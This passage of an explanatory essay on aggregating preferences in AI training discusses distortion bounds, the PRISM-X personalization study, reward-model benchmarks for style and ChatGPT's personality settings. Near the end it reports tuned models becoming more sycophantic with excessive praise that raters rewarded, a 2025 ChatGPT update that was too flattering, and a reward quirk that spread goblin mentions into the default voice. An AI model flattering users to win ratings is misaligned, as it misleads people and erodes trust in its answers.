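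In a typical case, when the developer also caps extreme scores, the worst loss is roughly proportional to η times the size of the largest mismatch. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to η, as it does for Nash learning. According to the paper's summary for general readers, standard training does not usually break down just because users have different preferences. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the model's own recent answers, which is a simpler change than adopting a new rule.

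Such guarantees don't ensure that most readers see their favourite style, as Profile A shows. With η at 10, Bradley-Terry scoring and Nash learning both favour plain prose, which gives readers an average of 3.6. The best single policy would give them 4.4, so the distortion is 1.22, far below the limit of 5. Both methods do fairly well by this standard, although four readers in five never see the style they like best. Even a distortion of 1 would raise the average only to 4.4, because distortion compares a method with the best policy that treats everyone alike.

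### What developers would have to collect

To learn whether plain prose is a compromise or a favourite, a developer needs to know which choices came from the same person. Suppose every reader compares plain with lyrical and then plain with wry. In Profile A, 20 percent of readers pick plain both times, and in Profile C, 60 percent do. Asking readers to pick their favourite of the three drafts would reveal the same difference with one question.

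The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes more general results of this kind. When answers differ along a fixed set of features and certain other conditions hold, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people have each kind of taste. A developer could then aim for any balance between average satisfaction and fairness. Under different conditions, asking people to pick the best of three answers also reveals nearly everything about how tastes vary.

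Some developers have had data of this kind but discarded the useful part. The InstructGPT contractors' rankings, for example, would show whether people who put one answer first put another second or last, but standard training splits each ranking into separate pairs and ignores that they came from one person. Gölz and colleagues' lower limit on distortion applies to Bradley-Terry training and Nash learning even when every person makes many comparisons, so richer data would help only if developers also changed the training method.

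Rankings still leave out how much people care. A developer could ask readers in the lyrical camp whether they would rather have the plain draft for certain or toss a coin between lyrical and wry. The coin toss is worth an average of 5 to them, so those who value plain at 3 should choose the toss and those who value it at 8 should choose the plain draft. The survey also mentions using the time annotators take to choose, which requires no extra effort from them. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, although a hurried annotator may also be fast.

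Neither method shows whether one reader's score of 10 is worth as much as another's. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a reasonable convention but still a decision about how much each person's satisfaction counts.

### Different answers for different groups

Knowing annotators' identities also lets a developer give different groups different answers. If the groups do not overlap, the developer can train a separate policy for each. But one person may be a poet, a teenager and a customer in Malaysia at once, and training a separate policy for every combination would leave very little data for each.

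Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that keeps a set of probabilities for each group, combines those of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after the user makes one comparison. With enough data, no fixed policy can noticeably beat this method in head-to-head votes within any group. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more.

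The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. It learned from one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers measured satisfaction with ratings they had held back. In the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which served everyone the same mixture. A smaller study used six answers to one question, with ratings that a language model had made up. The coffee ratings came from real people whose tastes differed, but neither study involved writing style or trained a language model.

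How much this would help readers depends on how far the members of each group share tastes. If a developer could sort the readers of Profile A into their three camps, the method would learn to give each camp its favourite, and average satisfaction would rise to 9.2. If the developer knew only readers' ages, and every age group contained the three camps in the same proportions, every group would get plain prose. Brodkey and colleagues proved that when group membership contains no information about taste, no method can improve on the general limit.

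The best-documented grouping for literary style separates trained readers from general readers, and it would explain less than a tenth of the variation in the choices that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected. Other groupings might better predict a taste for plain or lyrical writing. But if broad groups predict taste this poorly, a developer would have to learn each reader's preferences individually.

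## Matching the style to the reader

If every reader in Profile A got their favourite style instead of plain prose, average satisfaction would rise from 3.6 to 9.2. But when researchers tuned a model to individual people, those people liked it only slightly more in blind tests than a model tuned on everyone's choices together.

### A blind test with 530 people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, built on PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people giving inconsistent scores. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had written prompts for PRISM and rated chatbots' answers. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four models:

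- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained on people's preferences.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO training on the choices of all PRISM participants.
- The individually tuned model trained on the same choices but also learned who had made each one.
- The prompted model received a written description of the user. Some descriptions gave only demographic details, and others added a summary of the person's past conversations and ratings. Some participants got a version with 8 billion parameters and others one with 70 billion.

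The individually tuned model learns a code for each person, made of ten vectors that go in front of the prompt as if they were words. Each code is a weighted mix of K codes that everyone shares:

e_i = w_i1·v_1 + … + w_iK·v_K

Training therefore has to learn only K weights for person i. For each comparison, it tries to reduce

α · L(the person's own code) + (1 − α) · L(a generic code)

L is the usual DPO loss, and α sets how much weight the individual gets. The second term trains a generic code for people who aren't in the training data.

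Each participant wrote an opening prompt and picked the best of four unlabelled answers. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said how much they would hypothetically pay for each. They did this once on any topic they liked, once on their values, once on something controversial and once on their emotional wellbeing.

| Model | Share of first-answer choices | Rating compared with generic (100-point scale) | Weekly price compared with generic |
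|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but individual tuning beat pooled tuning by only 1.46 points. When participants chose between the two tuned models' first answers, they chose the individually tuned model's answer 53 percent of the time. After the full conversations, the difference in how often each tuned model ranked first could easily be due to chance.

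The strongest evidence against the aggregation argument is that the pooled model learned from people all over the world and still delivered three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. In Profile A, by contrast, four readers in five would choose a model matched to their taste over one that wrote only plain prose. Kirk and colleagues point out that one might expect training on people who want contradictory things to serve each of them worse, but they did not find this.

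Participants' choices were noisy, which would make any real gap look smaller. Even within one round, a participant's ratings and ranking agreed on the best model only 69 percent of the time. But that much noise could hardly reduce a preference shared by 80 percent of people to a 53 percent share.

### Why individual tuning may have gained so little

The participants may have had similar tastes, or the model may have learned little about how their tastes differed. It had little data to learn from. PRISM averages about 46 ratings per person, from about five conversations, and the models that wrote the answers had instructions to stay under 50 words. People who love wry prose can't show it if none of the short answers they choose from is wry.

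The tuned models' first answers were also short, averaging 355 characters, or about 60 words. Training can give a model a distinctive voice, as it did for the models tuned on an author's books, but in this study an 8-billion-parameter model had to infer people's tastes from their ratings of brief replies, many of them about values or politics. The study is a much better test of personalizing general conversation than of personalizing prose.

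The pooled model may also have partly matched its answers to individual tastes. If people who ask for poems tend to like lyrical answers and people who ask about tax tend to like plain ones, ordinary DPO can train a model to serve both without information about who is asking. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could explain the small gap, since returning participants may have raised the same topics in the same way. But it would not help two readers who ask for the same station description and want different styles.

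Much of the pooled model's lead over the generic one probably came from length. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer raised the odds that a participant would choose it by 57 percent. The tuned models' first answers were about 49 characters longer than the generic model's, which by a rough calculation would raise their odds by 25 percent. The pooled model's actual advantage was 31 percent.

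The individually tuned model kept a significant lead over the generic one after the researchers adjusted for length, so the personal codes may have captured more than preferences about length. A useful control would give each participant a model tuned to somebody else. If participants liked that model as much as their own, the small advantage would come from the training method rather than from matching the model to the person.

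The prompted model's poor result also has more than one explanation. Its answers were the shortest, and adjusting for length removed most of its disadvantage. Ratings were lowest, averaging 52, when the prompt described the person only by demographic details. They averaged 59, about the same as for the generic model, when it included a summary of the person's preferences. This fits the earlier finding that broad groups are poor predictors of a reader's taste, although Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the prompted versions as minimal. They add that larger commercial models would probably make better use of such descriptions.

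People's stated preferences for AI behaviour seemed to last. When participants were shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People find it easy to agree with their own words, and 47 percent edited the description when given the chance, but most edits were small.

### More specific, slightly less opinionated

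If pooling makes writing bland, preference training should make answers vaguer and more hedged. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the models' answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.46 points higher than the others on specificity (concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes) and 0.11 points lower on opinionatedness (willingness to take clear positions).

The first result counts against the critics, while the second fits their argument, though the change is tiny. Participants also preferred specific answers. Among answers of the same length, each extra point on the specificity scale went with a rating almost five points higher. Participants rated opinionated answers no better or worse than others, so the small loss of opinion probably did not come from people rating it down.

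These figures combine the two tuned models, so they don't isolate the effect of pooling. The grades also don't measure house style. For example, a description of a station can give the exact departure time and still end in that style, with a whistle that pierces the silence.

### Can a reward model follow a stated taste?

A developer could skip the ratings and ask readers what they like. Training could use their answers only if the reward model scored the wry draft highest for a reader who asked for wry prose and lowest for one who can't stand it.

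In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 165,888 pairs of answers built from 24 questions. They invented 288 users, each with a set of values taken from a real survey respondent and preferences on four aspects of style: length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. The best models picked the right answer more than 99 percent of the time when they were given only the preferences that mattered for a pair, but only about 75 percent of the time when they were given the full profile, with about 200 statements about values and four about style.

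The 99 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because Ghate and colleagues kept only the questions on which GPT-4.1 had scored perfectly when given the relevant preferences. The style differences were also crude. Long answers averaged 218 words and concise ones 49, a gap much easier to detect than the difference between wry and plain prose.

Without a profile, most of the models preferred long, cold and hard-to-read answers. But they did respond to requests about style. When one answer matched a user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, they picked the stylistic match about 33 percentage points more often.

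In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave models a harder choice. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in qualities such as formality, technicality and structure. They then wrote a separate request to suit each answer. For a definition of armed robbery, one request was for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation for a safety workshop with teenagers.

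The best of 24 reward models chose the intended answer in 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the choice was among all four answers, the best model was right 49 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On writing tasks, the best dedicated reward model was right only 45 percent of the time. Rewording the request without changing its meaning often changed the ranking too. That reward model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings only 58 percent of the time.

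If a reward model picks the wrong style this often, strong training could easily exaggerate the mistake, though Zhou and Li did not train a writing model to test this. In their evaluation, a language model wrote each request for a particular answer. That answer counts as the right one, but a real reader might prefer another.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is less informative about stated preferences than its name suggests. It paired answers that covered the points a particular user cared about with answers that avoided them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94 percent in its best subject area, but in the main test the models saw nothing about the user. They could still do better than chance partly because human raters found the answers that avoided the user's points somewhat less helpful in general. The points also mostly concerned what an answer should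 cover, not how it should sound.

When Ma and colleagues also gave the reward models the user's past questions, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a second model first turned those questions into a short list of what the user probably wanted. As in the test by Ghate and colleagues, the reward models had more trouble finding the relevant preference than applying it. A developer might therefore do better with one clear sentence about style than with a long profile.

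All three benchmarks use answers written by AI, and real people's choices are harder to predict. In a separate part of PRISM-X, GPT-4o read each participant's profile and four conversations, then predicted how that person had ranked the models. It identified the person's favourite 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed 69 percent of the time.

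### Personalities in a settings menu

Assistants already let users choose a style to some extent. As of autumn 2026, OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT lists a default personality, described as clear and neutral, and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. When asked how photosynthesis works, the Efficient version begins by saying that light energy converts carbon dioxide and water into glucose and oxygen, while the Cynical version begins, "Plants have figured out how to eat sunlight, which is frankly showing off".

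Users can also adjust individual habits of the assistant. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* describes settings that OpenAI added in December 2025 for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each of which can be set to more, less or default. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains how to write custom instructions, which tell the assistant about the user and how they want it to respond. Kirk and colleagues note that personalization is now standard in widely used AI services and usually works by adding information about the user to the prompt.

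Changing the personality does not remove every shared habit. OpenAI's page shows a sample reply from each of the seven versions to someone about to give a big presentation, and six of the replies include advice to breathe. The Candid and Quirky replies also use the "not X, but Y" construction that readers complain about, describing the speaker's job as not to impress the audience but to help or inform it. These are only examples OpenAI chose, but they suggest that a menu can vary the tone more easily than the underlying habits.

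The personalities also don't apply to everything ChatGPT writes. If a user asks for an email, a social media post or a résumé, the style follows the request and its context. Much of the writing that people complain about is of this kind. Even a perfect setting would match the tastes of the user who asked for an email, which may differ from those of the person who reads it.

There is little public evidence on how many people change the default. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, writes that most people have never opened the settings, but gives no figures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy, a personality since withdrawn, accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses. This is one option's share of responses, so it doesn't show how many users kept the default. Those who did may have liked it, or may not have known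 they had a choice.

The Nerdy personality affected other users too. OpenAI had trained its models to be playful when they received the Nerdy instructions, and the reward for this tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy responses came to contain two-thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as other ChatGPT responses. But during training, mentions of these creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

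OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. By then, training for GPT-5.5 had begun, and that model mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, even though users could never select Nerdy in it. Developers who train one model to have several voices therefore can't assume that the voices will stay separate. In this case, a style from a small minority of responses spread to the default voice and made it odder, the opposite of what critics of pooling would predict.

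### New users and flattery

When someone opens an assistant for the first time, it has no history to learn from. In PRISM-X, the individually tuned model would use the generic code for this person, which captures the preferences participants shared. A new reader in Profile A would probably get plain prose again, even if the system served everyone else well.

The developer could ask new users to choose between a few sample answers. Participants in PRISM-X gave methods like this, which rely on people's explicit choices or stated preferences, an average acceptability of 74 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history averaged 53. But answering takes effort, and users who skip the questions still get the default style.

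Tailoring a model to its reader can also make it flatter them. The two tuned models in PRISM-X scored half a point higher than the others on sycophancy, which covers excessive agreement and unwarranted praise, and 0.63 points higher on acting like a friend instead of a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait, even after the researchers accounted for length and the other traits. In longer conversations, sycophancy from either the model or the user tended to bring more from the other at the next turn.

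Pooled training can cause this as well, and the published comparison does not separate the two tuned models. But the participants judged conversations that lasted minutes, and people may tire of praise over time. When an update made ChatGPT too flattering in 2025, Fortune quoted a comment that flattering answers probably win side-by-side tests, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere.

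Tuning a model to each reader's choices could make the problem worse for some people and better for others. Pooling averages out differences in how much people like praise. An individually tuned model would give more praise to readers who enjoy it more than most and less to those who can't bear it.
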